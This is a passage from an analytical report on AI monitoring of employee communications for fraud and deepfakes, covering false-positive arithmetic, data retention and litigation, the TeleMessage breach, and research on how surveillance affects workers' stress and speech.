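Ho and colleagues give a similar example of 100,000 interactions, in which a defence stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99% of innocent interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an attack, 8.3% when one in 1,000 is, and 0.9% when one in 10,000 is. The defence and its AUC are the same in all three cases.

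A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If the example firm sends every flagged message to such a check, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, about 20 of the 2,000 false flags and 3.4 of the 3.8 true ones remain. Precision rises to about 15%, and the average employee gets a false flag about once in 500 working days. But the firm misses about 0.6 harmful messages a day instead of 0.2.

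| Checks at the example firm | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 3.8 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Independent second check | 3.4 | 20 | 15% |
| Second check that repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 3.4 | 400 | 0.8% |

The last row is probably closer to what a firm would get. Two checks are independent if an error by the first on a message doesn't make an error by the second more likely. But two programs that read the same text will often make the same mistake. A real finance director who needs an urgent, confidential payment while travelling looks suspicious to both, for the same reasons. Detectors that learned from the same dataset, as all nine in the DF26 test did, are also likely to miss some of the same fakes. Ho and colleagues point out that on a call, a good generator and heavy compression can weaken several kinds of evidence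 at once, so a fake that gets past one check is more likely to get past the next.

A human reviewer is not fully independent either, because the reviewer usually sees the monitor's score and explanation first. People also make many errors. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people playing an online game made 35,532 judgments about voice clips. They correctly identified 64.1% of the genuine clips, down from 72.7% in a similar study in 2021. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, so listeners seem to have become more suspicious of genuine speech. If people with those error rates reviewed 2,000 genuine clips that a detector had wrongly flagged, they would still call about 720 fake. Colleagues who know the voice and can ask questions should do better. The researchers' own software was right 94.5% of the time (Müller also works for Resemble AI).

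Calling back on a known number is much closer to an independent check, because the result doesn't depend on how the message reads or how the caller sounds.

### Alerts at banks

Financial firms have the longest experience with this problem because they have a duty to watch for market abuse. A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* summarises interviews with executives at 16 firms. The largest firms scan 10 to 20 million messages a day, partly because each press of the enter key in a chat counts as a message. Most interviewees said that more than 90% of their alerts were false, and some put the figure as high as 99%.

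The industry calls this share a "false positive rate", but it is the share of alerts that are wrong, so precision is between 1% and 10%. A far smaller share of innocent messages trigger alerts. One global bank scanned 5.5 million messages a day and got 7,000 alerts, according to Saifr's *Top 3 challenges driving AI adoption in electronic communications surveillance*. If 95% of those alerts were wrong, the bank wrongly flagged only about 0.12% of innocent messages, a quarter of the rate assumed for the example firm, but still had about 6,650 false alerts to deal with every day.

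Reviewers and managers told A-Team's researchers that they spent 40% to 60% of their time on alerts that came to nothing, and several said their highest-risk areas got too little attention as a result. 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), co-sponsored by a compliance vendor, quotes one global bank's estimate that an institution like it might get 650,000 alerts a year from electronic messages. Yet 80% of the firms surveyed had 20 or fewer people reviewing such alerts each day. If 20 people had to review all 650,000, they would have less than four minutes for each. In practice, 1LoD reports, automated tools sort many of the alerts first, and firms appear to rely heavily on filtering or sampling.

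These numbers need some caution because Saifr, which commissioned A-Team's interviews, sells AI surveillance software and benefits if the older systems look bad. Many of those systems are five to ten years old and depend on word lists. The figures are therefore better evidence about large-scale message monitoring than about the newest language models.

### Who is wrongly flagged more often

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between people. Speech recognition generally makes more mistakes with accents and dialects that were rare in its training data, and a content monitor then analyses the faulty transcript. One firm in A-Team's interviews reported transcription accuracy of more than 92%, which could still leave several wrong words in every hundred, with more for some speakers than others.

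Second-language writers face a similar problem in text. Ho and colleagues warn that their signs of manipulation may produce more false positives in unfamiliar languages, cultures and workplaces, because what counts as a normal request or an abrupt reply varies. They recommend reporting error rates separately for each language and setting. In 1LoD's survey, 26% of firms monitored five languages or fewer, down from 46% in 2024, but banks said it was difficult to keep detection consistent across languages and cultures.

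Disabled employees may have particular trouble with identity checkers. If someone speaks through a speech-generating device, a detector can correctly flag the voice as synthetic and lead a reviewer to wrongly conclude that the caller is an impostor. Detectors that rely on blinking or a steady gaze could misjudge people whose condition affects either. A stammer or changes caused by illness could also keep a speaker's voice from matching their enrolled sample.

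These are reasons to expect unequal errors, but direct measurements are much scarcer. Delgado and colleagues recruited people from several demographic groups but give one set of detection rates for everyone. Pindrop and Resemble AI advertise single accuracy figures, and Resemble AI says it covers 51 languages but doesn't give a rate for each. To find out whether its monitor is equally accurate for all staff, an employer would have to test it on their speech and writing.

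Human review may not correct the imbalance. Müller and Choong cite earlier research in which preconceptions about accents misled people judging whether a voice was real. Even a small difference matters at the volumes above. If the example firm's monitor had a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.5% for one group of employees, each employee in that group would average two false flags a week instead of one.

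### Fewer false alarms, and flags as prompts

Defenders of monitoring reply that newer models produce fewer false alarms. One firm in A-Team's interviews cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000 by tuning a language model. That saves reviewers a lot of time, but the account doesn't include how many of the eliminated alerts were real violations, so the drop alone doesn't show that the monitor became more accurate.

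Better evidence comes from tests that measure both missed cases and false alarms. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of alerts about possible money laundering, fixed rules caught 78% of the suspicious cases, but only 18% of their alerts were correct. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate, the rules got 0.29 and a system using a language model got 0.62. Another machine-learning method got 0.56, so most of the gain did not require a language model. In *ReguSim* (2026), which tested current models on trading records, Claude Fable had an F1 of 0.84 for spoofing (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them) and 0.73 for wash trading (in effect, trading with oneself). Another model, Kimi, found more cases of manipulation but raised more false alerts. Neither study used staff messages, and in both the harmful cases were far more common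 than in the example firm's traffic. Still, the results make it plausible that a modern monitor would be much more accurate than a word list.

A small increase in the share of innocent interactions a monitor lets through can make its alerts much more reliable. In Ho and colleagues' example, where one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, raising that share from 99% to 99.9% raises precision (the proportion of alerts that are real attacks) from 8.3% to 47.4%.

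Defenders also argue that a flag need not be an accusation. Fraunhofer's prototype, which can run on a participant's own laptop, displays the probability that a call contains a deepfake. The participant is then supposed to ask specific questions or call back on another channel. Ho and colleagues mention an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the recipient asked something only the real person would know. A firm can tolerate many more false alarms of this kind than ones that lead to a human resources investigation.

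This works best when the firm limits the check to requests where a mistake would be expensive. The example firm might check only the 400 messages a day that ask someone to pay a new account or change bank details. If 2 of the 4 harmful messages were among them, the monitor would raise about 1.9 true flags and 2 false ones at the original error rates, so nearly half would be correct. It would miss the other two harmful messages, including any from an impostor who wants information instead of money. But the accounts department could make every call, because there would be only about four prompts a day.

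With 2,000 prompts a day, people would probably start dismissing them, and a correct warning doesn't prevent an attack if nobody acts on it. A warning can also arrive after the victim has sent the payment. Ho and colleagues therefore want tests to measure how many attacks a defence stops before the victim acts, compared with a group that has no defence, and how many honest conversations it interrupts. They have proposed such a test but have not yet run one.

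## What is stored, for how long, and who can obtain it

When a monitor prompts a clerk to ring the director, the call takes a few minutes, but the monitor may keep a record of the prompt for years. Most of the records it keeps are about people who did nothing wrong.

### What a monitor leaves behind

The invoice request sent to the example firm's clerk could leave at least six kinds of record. Products differ, so the last column gives only the usual places.

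| Record | What it could hold in this case | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | The text, attachment, sender and time | The employer's email or chat service, often with a second copy at the monitoring vendor |
| Recording and transcript | The call, if the false director had telephoned | The meeting-software or note-taking company |
| Voice or face template | The real director's enrolled sample | The employer or the identity-checking vendor |
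| Scores and flags | The risk score and the suspected type of attack | The monitoring vendor's system and the employer's logs |
| Reviewer's notes | An opinion on whether the clerk or the director did anything wrong | The employer's compliance or personnel files |
| Prompts and model outputs | The model's instructions, the message again, and the model's answer | The model provider, and sometimes the employer too |

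An identity checker turns a voice sample into a list of numbers called a template. Templates need more protection than passwords because a person can't change their voice if the template is stolen.

If a monitor relies on an outside language model, it sends the message to the model provider inside a prompt, and the provider may log both the prompt and the answer. OpenAI describes its retention periods in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It normally keeps text sent through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, in its logs for 30 days. It logs nothing for business customers that have a "zero data retention" agreement, and firms that use ChatGPT Enterprise choose the period themselves.

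Microsoft documents in unusual detail how it stores conversations with Copilot, its AI assistant. Purview, its compliance suite, copies each prompt and response into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. A compliance administrator can search this folder with eDiscovery tools, but it isn't designed for the employee to open. If an employer sets up a policy to capture what staff type into ChatGPT, Google Gemini or DeepSeek, it can make Purview keep that too. *Control 3.2*, judeper's unofficial guide to Copilot retention, also lists meeting recaps and drafted emails stored in mailboxes, and generated documents stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage services.

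Deletion takes longer than the period the firm sets. Suppose the firm sets Purview to delete Copilot conversations after one day. A scheduled job may take seven days to move an expired conversation to a second hidden folder. The conversation stays there for at least one more day, and the job may take another seven to delete it. The conversation can therefore last 16 days, and administrators can search it the whole time.

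If the firm instead sets Purview to keep conversations for 30 days and then delete them, a chat that an employee deletes on day 10 disappears from their screen, but administrators can still search it until after day 30. If the employee leaves the company, Purview moves whatever the policy still covers to an inactive mailbox, which administrators can also search. A legal hold, an instruction to preserve material for a lawsuit or investigation, suspends permanent deletion while it lasts.

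### How retention sets the size of the risk

Once a store has been running for longer than its retention period, its size is easy to calculate:

stored messages = messages per day × working days kept

The example firm's staff send 400,000 messages a day. The firm would hold 8.4 million messages if it kept them for a month (21 working days) and 700 million if it kept them for seven years (1,750 working days). The monitor would catch the same fraud each day in both cases, and a thief may be equally likely to get in, but one who copied the seven-year store would take about 83 times as many messages, or 70,000 per employee instead of 840.

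Flags accumulate too. With the single check described earlier, the firm gets about 2,000 false flags a day, or 42,000 a month. After seven years it would have 3.5 million false flags and about 6,650 correct ones. An employee who stayed all seven years would have about 350 false flags on file. Unless reviewers had marked each one as a mistake, a new manager could easily take the file for a history of suspicious behaviour.

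A long retention period also covers more people. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, the seven-year store contains messages from roughly 7,000 former employees, who may not know that the firm still has them.

### Why employers keep the records

Financial regulations require firms to keep copies of business communications, and public bodies have similar duties to preserve a record of what officials did. But a duty to keep a message doesn't obviously extend to a mood score that software calculated from it. A bank may need to keep flags and reviewers' notes to prove to a regulator that it looked for market abuse, but a retailer would need another reason to keep them.

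Investigators also need old messages. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* warns that organisations without a retention policy risk losing data they need for audits, lawsuits and security investigations. A retention period can also be too short. The false auditor described earlier put one harmless-looking question to each of three clerks over six weeks, so a firm that kept messages for a month would have deleted the first question before the third arrived. Three months of messages, rather than seven years, would be enough to connect the questions in that attack.

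Vendors have their own reason to keep data, which they can use to improve their models. *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, points out that the easiest data for an AI company to obtain is what already flows through its product, such as meeting transcripts. This is a much weaker reason for the employer, because the vendor gets most of the benefit while the employer's staff bear the risk. Training is also hard to reverse, because deleting a transcript doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

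The best argument for keeping records may be that workers need them. An employee might have to prove that a manager harassed her in chat, told her to work unpaid hours, or praised her work a week before dismissing her for poor performance. An employee who was wrongly flagged by the monitor needs the original message, the score and the reviewer's notes to contest the result. If the employer deletes everything after 30 days, the evidence may be gone before the employee finds a lawyer.

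That argument only works if employees can get the records. In Purview, the compliance administrator runs the searches, so the employer can search seven years of messages immediately, while the employee may have to sue to see them. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a college writing teacher, Arianna Anaya, who discovered that an administrator was reading her comments on students' papers in the college's course software. A colleague printed out the comments and criticised her tone. A few months later, the college did not renew her contract, although Anaya doesn't know exactly why.

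### The TeleMessage breach

TeleMessage, an Israeli company, sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat to governments and businesses that needed to archive their messages. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, but TeleMessage's version also sent a copy of every incoming and outgoing message to a remote server. The company nonetheless claimed in a video that the app kept Signal's security intact.

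Few people had heard of the product until spring 2025, when a Reuters photographer took a picture of Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using it at a cabinet meeting. A hacker broke in within days. The hacker told journalists that the break-in took 15 to 20 minutes and that the motive was curiosity about how secure the system was (Lee and Cox, 2025, *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*).

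TeleMessage's server occasionally captured snapshots of passing data for debugging, and the hacker obtained them. They contained fragments of readable messages on their way to the archive, along with usernames and passwords that the hacker used to log in to the company's administration panel. One screen there listed contact details for what may have been 747 officials of US Customs and Border Protection. Lee and Cox phoned some of the numbers, and one person who answered confirmed their name and employer. A stolen message from a group that appeared to belong to Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency firm, discussed how many Senate Democrats would support a bill the Senate was considering.

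The hacker did not obtain messages from Waltz or other cabinet members. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange whose employees' details appeared in the data, said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed sensitive customer information. Later that month, DDoSecrets, a group that publishes leaked data, released 410 gigabytes of memory snapshots from the archive server. Lee analyzed them and identified hundreds of TeleMessage customers, including JP Morgan and the Washington, D.C. police. Lee also studied the app's source code and concluded that TeleMessage itself could read customers' chats.

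Lee and Cox did not report any use of AI in TeleMessage's archive, but an AI monitor that sent encrypted chats to a central server would need the same readable copy. The hacker did not have to break Signal's encryption because TeleMessage's server held readable messages. Poor security made the theft easy, but without the extra copy there would have been no messages on that server to steal. A strict retention limit might not have helped, because the messages were in debugging snapshots, which people rarely consider when they set a limit for an archive.

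Any system that can read everything is a target because an attacker who gets into it doesn't have to break into 10,000 accounts one at a time. The attacker can also use its flags to find messages that are likely to be sensitive, and can run a language model over 700 million stolen messages just as an employer can. Meta has exposed data it held about its own employees, and intruders have got into telephone companies' wiretap systems.

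### What monitoring software passes to other companies

Data can also reach outside companies without a break-in. In May 2026, researchers from Northeastern University, Vanderbilt, Columbia and the University of California, Berkeley published an investigation of nine widely used monitoring products, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2. They signed up as an employer, set up the software, logged in as a worker, and recorded everything the websites and apps sent to outside companies.

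All nine products sent out identifying details such as names, email addresses and employers. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), the resulting report, counts 121 instances, 76 of which involved managers' details. Recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, an advertising company. The products also sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses and pages visited, to 145 outside domains, including one owned by the Russian search company Yandex. Each product contacted between 14 and 54 of these domains. Only two of the nine vendors named any recipients in their public policies, and both lists were incomplete.

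*Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses* (Feiner, 2026) reports that two vendors disputed the findings. Deputy said the researchers had confused marketing cookies on its public website with its secure employee application. Stephanie Nguyen, who led the study, replied that they had followed a worker's whole route from the home page through the login, and that personal details went to outsiders whenever anyone used the application. Time Doctor said it shared no activity records, screenshots or web usage from its monitoring features with advertisers or data brokers.

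Time Doctor's statement and the study's results could both be true. The researchers recorded names, email addresses and browsing details leaving the products, but did not report that any vendor had passed on the text of messages. Most of the nine products track time and activity, so the study is weak evidence about content monitors like Aware. It is much stronger evidence that an employer can't learn where its data goes by reading a vendor's privacy policy. To find out, the example firm would have to record the traffic itself, as the researchers did, or pay someone to do it.

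### Courts and opponents in litigation

A lawsuit can override a company's chosen retention period, even when the people whose data it holds have nothing to do with the dispute. This happened to OpenAI's customers in May 2025, when magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright infringement case brought by The New York Times and other news publishers. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it covered even temporary chats and the outputs that paying API customers received.

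The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. A small firm on the Team plan therefore lost its 30-day deletion, as did any monitoring vendor that used an ordinary API account. If the example firm's monitor had sent every message through such an account, OpenAI would have accumulated records relating to nearly 40 million messages before the order ended.

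The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had listed. In October 2025, OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could see it, and that it would not hand the data over "at this time".

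In a separate order, Wang told OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs of ChatGPT conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it would invade users' privacy. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards: a sample of 20 million instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the logs. Removing identifying details would probably protect office messages less well, since a message about closing a particular branch can identify its author even without a name. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

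The 20 million conversations have since become evidence. In an October 2026 filing, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying among them, or about one per 830,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). By OpenAI's count, nearly all of these people's conversations were useless for proving verbatim copying, although Wang had reasoned that logs without the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence. The court had not ruled on the motion when OpenAI filed.

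Deleting records also carries legal risks. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant material, so it can't delete those records once a suit is threatened. It can, however, decide beforehand not to create them. The preservation order didn't affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers because there was nothing to preserve. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reported that some corporate lawyers now avoid creating meeting records by removing AI notetakers before the discussion begins.

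### Lawsuits over meeting recorders

The companies that make these notetakers also face lawsuits over what they keep. The furthest along is a proposed class action in California against Otter.ai. The plaintiffs allege that its software recorded and transcribed private conversations without everyone's consent, and that the company used the recordings to train its models. Otter discloses the training in its privacy policy and says users give "explicit permission" by ticking a box, according to an NPR report carried by LAist. But a user can't consent for everyone else on the call.

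Otter argued that it only provided a service for the meeting's host. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping, privacy and biometric claims proceed. The law firm Baird Holm's summary, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), explains that the alleged reuse of the data was central. If Otter kept conversations for its own commercial purposes, a court could treat it as an outside eavesdropper instead of the host's tool. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. The ruling means only that the allegations are plausible enough for the case to continue.

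The suits against Fireflies.ai concern voiceprints, which are measurements that distinguish one person's voice from another's. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Katelin Cruz says she attended an online meeting of an Illinois community organisation in November 2025, where another participant had switched on Fireflies. She alleges that it analysed her voice to attribute statements to her in the transcript. Illinois law requires notice and written consent for this, and Cruz also alleges that Fireflies had no public policy on when it would destroy the data, according to National Law Review's *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note‑Takers* (2026). Ethan Fricker brought a similar case in Illinois in March 2026, and another is pending in California. By the summer of 2026, no court had ruled on whether Fireflies broke the law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means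 for Companies*.

Granola, which was sued in July 2026, captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no bot appears in the list of participants. The complaint alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, a choice the other people in the meeting don't have.

Whether a company kept any data may affect whether people can sue it. Lee found a plausible injury in the allegation that Otter recorded, transcribed and kept private conversations. A month earlier, a court in the same district had dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs said Gemini could read sensitive messages but did not identify any personal information that it actually accessed. The plaintiffs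 have since amended their complaint.

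## How being monitored changes what people say and do

An employee who knows that the firm may keep a message for seven years has a reason to word it carefully, or not to send it. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech or action because they think someone is watching. At work, staff may stay silent, write in blander and more guarded words, or move the conversation to a personal phone, a private app or a corridor, which compliance departments call off-channel communication. Some of the speech that disappears is gossip, but some, such as talk of forming a union, may be legally protected. For an employer that bought the monitor for security, the most harmful loss is that staff stop reporting mistakes and suspicions.

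### How each reaction could weaken security

Suppose the clerk at the example firm pays the false invoice and realises an hour later that something was wrong. The firm needs the clerk to speak up at once, but a clerk whom the monitor has wrongly flagged many times may prefer to wait and hope. Someone who notices a colleague asking odd questions may also hesitate to name that colleague in a message that software will score and store.

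The damage from guarded speech is less obvious. The clerk might report "a query on one supplier payment" instead of "I think I've just paid a criminal", so the security team might leave it until Monday. Guarded speech can also cause false alarms. An honest manager who writes "ring me, I'd rather not put this in chat" combines secrecy with a change of channel, which is a pattern that a fraud detector looks for.

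When employees talk on apps the monitor doesn't cover, it misses their messages, and impostors who use those apps become more believable. In the Hong Kong trading-company fraud of May 2024, the false finance chief made contact on WhatsApp. That looks less strange at a firm where everybody discusses payments on WhatsApp than at one where nobody does.

Some invented numbers show how much this might matter. If a monitor detects 95% of the harmful messages it scans, but a fifth of all harmful messages arrive through personal apps it doesn't scan, it detects 76% of them. Suppose staff independently report 30% of harmful approaches when they feel safe and only 10% when they don't. The firm then learns of about 83% of harmful messages if staff feel safe and 78% if they don't, so the monitor is still well worth having for this kind of attack. But if a manipulator talks to staff in person, the monitor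 detects nothing, and the firm's chance of hearing about it falls from 30% to 10%. Whether the firm is safer overall depends on how much of the danger bypasses the monitored channels and how strongly the monitor discourages people from reporting it.

### Stress, performance and misconduct

Nobody has measured those quantities well. Most workplace research is about software that tracks how much people work, which psychologists call electronic performance monitoring. Several teams have published meta-analyses of this research, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate.

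The largest meta-analysis, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022), covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but monitored workers had more stress. In Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, Ravid said there is "really very little evidence" that introducing monitoring by itself raises productivity. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), covered 73 samples and did find a small gain in how well people carried out their core tasks.

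*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 samples. It reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | .19 | .11 |
| Job satisfaction | −.02 (could be zero) | −.10 |
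| Overall performance | .05 (could be zero) | −.01 (could be zero) |
| Performance of core tasks | .11 | Not reported |
| Feeling that privacy was invaded | .34 | Not reported |
| Counterproductive behaviour | Not reported | .09 |

These effects are mostly small. If a firm monitored half its workforce and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of .11 would put about 54% of the monitored half above the median stress level, compared with 46% of the others. (The figures from 2020 include a correction for measurement error, which makes them slightly larger.)

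The last row is the most relevant to security. Counterproductive behaviour means voluntary acts that break an organisation's norms, such as loafing, wasting its resources or humiliating colleagues. Employers often monitor workers to reduce it, yet in 11 samples it was slightly more common among monitored workers. One explanation is that people who take monitoring as a sign of distrust try to get even. Misconduct could also lead to monitoring, since a firm with a lot of it has more reason to install monitoring, and only one of these studies took place in a laboratory. The result therefore doesn't prove that monitoring causes misconduct, but it makes it hard to assume that monitoring generally deters it.

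König (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* and reached much the same conclusion, finding no overall effect on performance, slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes to the job. König suggests that opposing effects may cancel out in the average. For example, monitoring might make one person more diligent and another resentful.

The averages also combine laboratory and workplace studies, which gave different results. In Siegel and colleagues' data, the correlation between monitoring and stress was .00 in laboratory studies and .16 in field studies. One laboratory study asked students to put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes, and experiments that short probably understate the stress of a permanent system.

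Difficult work seems to benefit least from monitoring. In *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, Kalischko and Riedl (2021) counted nine studies in which monitoring improved performance, four in which it reduced it and seven that found no effect. Counting studies this way ignores their size, so it is weaker evidence than a meta-analysis. In seven of the studies they reviewed, monitoring had a less favourable effect on performance when the task was harder. Deciding whether a colleague's request is suspicious is closer to a hard task than to data entry.

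Half of the studies in the 2022 meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the field research took place in call centres, where managers had long measured nearly everything. A security monitor scans an engineer's chats for leaks and doesn't measure output, so it might cause less pressure to work fast and more worry about being misunderstood. The correlations in the meta-analysis can't separate these two effects. Ravid and colleagues placed the content of personal email in the most invasive category, alongside bodily measurements, and noted that few studies had examined monitoring of that kind.

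### Which features change the reaction

Studies that compare one form of monitoring with another are more useful to an employer that has already decided to monitor. Ravid and colleagues called monitoring more invasive if it covered more kinds of behaviour, singled out individuals or gave them less control over it. More invasive systems were associated with worse attitudes to work (−.17) and, in six samples, worse performance (−.22). Workers who had some control over how or when they were monitored had better attitudes (.24).

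Transparency had a similar benefit. Workers who knew more about the monitoring had better attitudes overall (.24) and were more satisfied (.38), although only two samples tested whether transparency also reduced stress. Kalischko and Riedl list five studies in which a fuller announcement weakened the effect on stress. Announcing the monitoring takes little effort, so this evidence is probably good enough to act on. Announced monitoring may still cause stress, however. In the 2020 analysis, stress was higher under monitoring regardless of whether the system tracked tasks or people and whether it collected data continuously or now and then.

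The evidence on whether the purpose of monitoring matters is less consistent. In the same analysis, monitoring to judge performance was associated with worse attitudes (−.20), while monitoring for safety or administration was associated with very slightly better ones (.05, from only three samples). Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis, however, found the differences between purposes too small and uncertain to interpret. The first result would favour a security monitor, provided that staff believe security is its purpose. An employer can't convince them just by saying so, particularly after reports that US officials used AI to look for political disloyalty among federal staff.

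*An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, a later survey by Siegel, König and Jörg, collected 391 questionnaires from workers at 29 industrial organisations in Germany. More monitoring went with more stress. Contrary to expectation, this link was no weaker where workers thought the monitoring was meant to help them, where supervisors consulted them, or where the works council, which represents employees inside a German firm, had more influence.

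Earlier laboratory experiments had found that participation helped. The German survey may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but its researchers also offer the explanation that employees have little say over decisions made two or three levels above them. Participants in an experiment may be able to change the monitoring, while being consulted at work can mean just attending a presentation.

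Who sees the data may matter more. Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025), in *Who's watching you?*, asked 886 people to imagine software that monitored their work and showed the data either to them alone or to their manager as well. When managers had access, people felt their privacy was invaded more, worried more about evaluation and accepted the software less. A strong belief that data in companies should be transparent softened this reaction, but a good relationship with the manager, the manager's leadership style and the works council's support did not, even when the software reduced the workload.

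The comparison in the study by Wolff and colleagues fits security monitors unusually well, though people may react differently to a real system than to an imagined one. A deepfake detector that warns only the clerk can run on the same software as one that also notifies the clerk's manager, but the study suggests that staff would experience them quite differently.

Warnings may themselves be stressful, however. In the 2022 meta-analysis, monitoring that gave workers feedback had a correlation of .27 with stress, compared with −.02 for monitoring that didn't. That feedback was about the workers' own performance, unlike a warning that someone is impersonating the finance director. But a clerk who gets several mistaken warnings a day might still start to take them personally.

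The effect of monitoring depends partly on what workers are told about it. In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelancing platform Upwork, described in Scientific American, researchers let top performers turn off their monitoring software. Productivity dropped by nearly 20% among those given no explanation, but didn't fall among similar workers who were told that this freedom was a reward for impressive output. The software evidently had some effect on good workers, contrary to what the averages suggest, but praise kept their productivity up without it.

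### Bernstein's factory curtain

Removing observers can also raise output. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) found this at a mobile phone factory in southern China, where 14,000 people worked on open floors so that managers could see every line. Bernstein first placed three students on the lines as ordinary workers for a month. Only three senior managers knew who they were.

The students' new colleagues showed them faster ways to do each job, then told them to stop whenever a manager or customer came into view. Workers hid these methods because explaining them to management took too much effort and could get them into trouble, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. When important visitors came, one line sent its extra workers to a rest area because the rules allowed only one person at each station. Another line's whiteboard showed that it had met its target exactly every hour,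 but a student who watched the man supplying the numbers concluded that he wrote down 240 without looking at the screen.

Bernstein returned some months later to run an experiment. His team was hanging a curtain between two lines for a different test when a worker said they would be much more productive if the curtains went all the way round. Bernstein adopted the idea and enclosed two of the 16 production lines, chosen at random, for five months. Each line ran a day shift and a night shift, so he could compare four curtained line-shifts with 28 uncurtained ones.

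Output on the curtained lines rose from an average of 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, or about 11%, while the other lines stayed at around 218. Adjusting for lasting differences between lines reduces the gain to 15 to 17 units an hour, or roughly 7% to 8%. People sometimes work harder just because they know researchers are studying them, so Bernstein looked separately at the night shift, whose workers thought the curtain was for something the day shift was doing. Night output rose by 17% and day output by 6%, so awareness of being studied is unlikely to explain the gain.

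Workers attributed the gain about equally to fixing small problems on the spot, trying out new methods before having to justify them, and avoiding interruptions from outsiders. They also began to learn each other's jobs and said the line felt more like a team.

With the curtain in place, engineers still monitored each line's output electronically and came when a line stopped, but the workers gained privacy as a group over how they produced that output. The nearest office equivalent might be a firm that checks every payment but doesn't read what the accounts team says while preparing it. Zapier does the opposite, pressing staff to hold their discussions in public channels. If Zapier's managers resemble the factory's other employees, some may post what looks good and discuss the rest elsewhere.

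The experiment covered two production lines in one factory, so it is limited evidence about conversation. The hidden behaviour there was mostly useful, but a curtain round an accounts department could also hide theft. Still, Bernstein assigned the curtains at random and measured real output for months, so the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than most of the correlations above. It also gives good reason to think that the records a monitor collects may show what people have learned to display.

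### Chilled speech outside work

Most research on speech itself has studied government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about internet monitoring by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney examined whether people then became less willing to read about terrorism on Wikipedia. He took 48 English-language articles matching terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a list that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He then compared the articles' monthly page views before and after June 2013, using 32 months of data and more than 81 million views.

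Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research institute where Penney was a fellow, puts the fall in traffic at nearly 30%. Common Dreams (2016) reported 20%, perhaps because the two accounts summarise the same series differently. Penney also had 415 internet users rate how sensitive each topic was, and traffic fell further for topics that raised more privacy concerns. One would expect this pattern if fear, and not just boredom with the subject, kept readers away.

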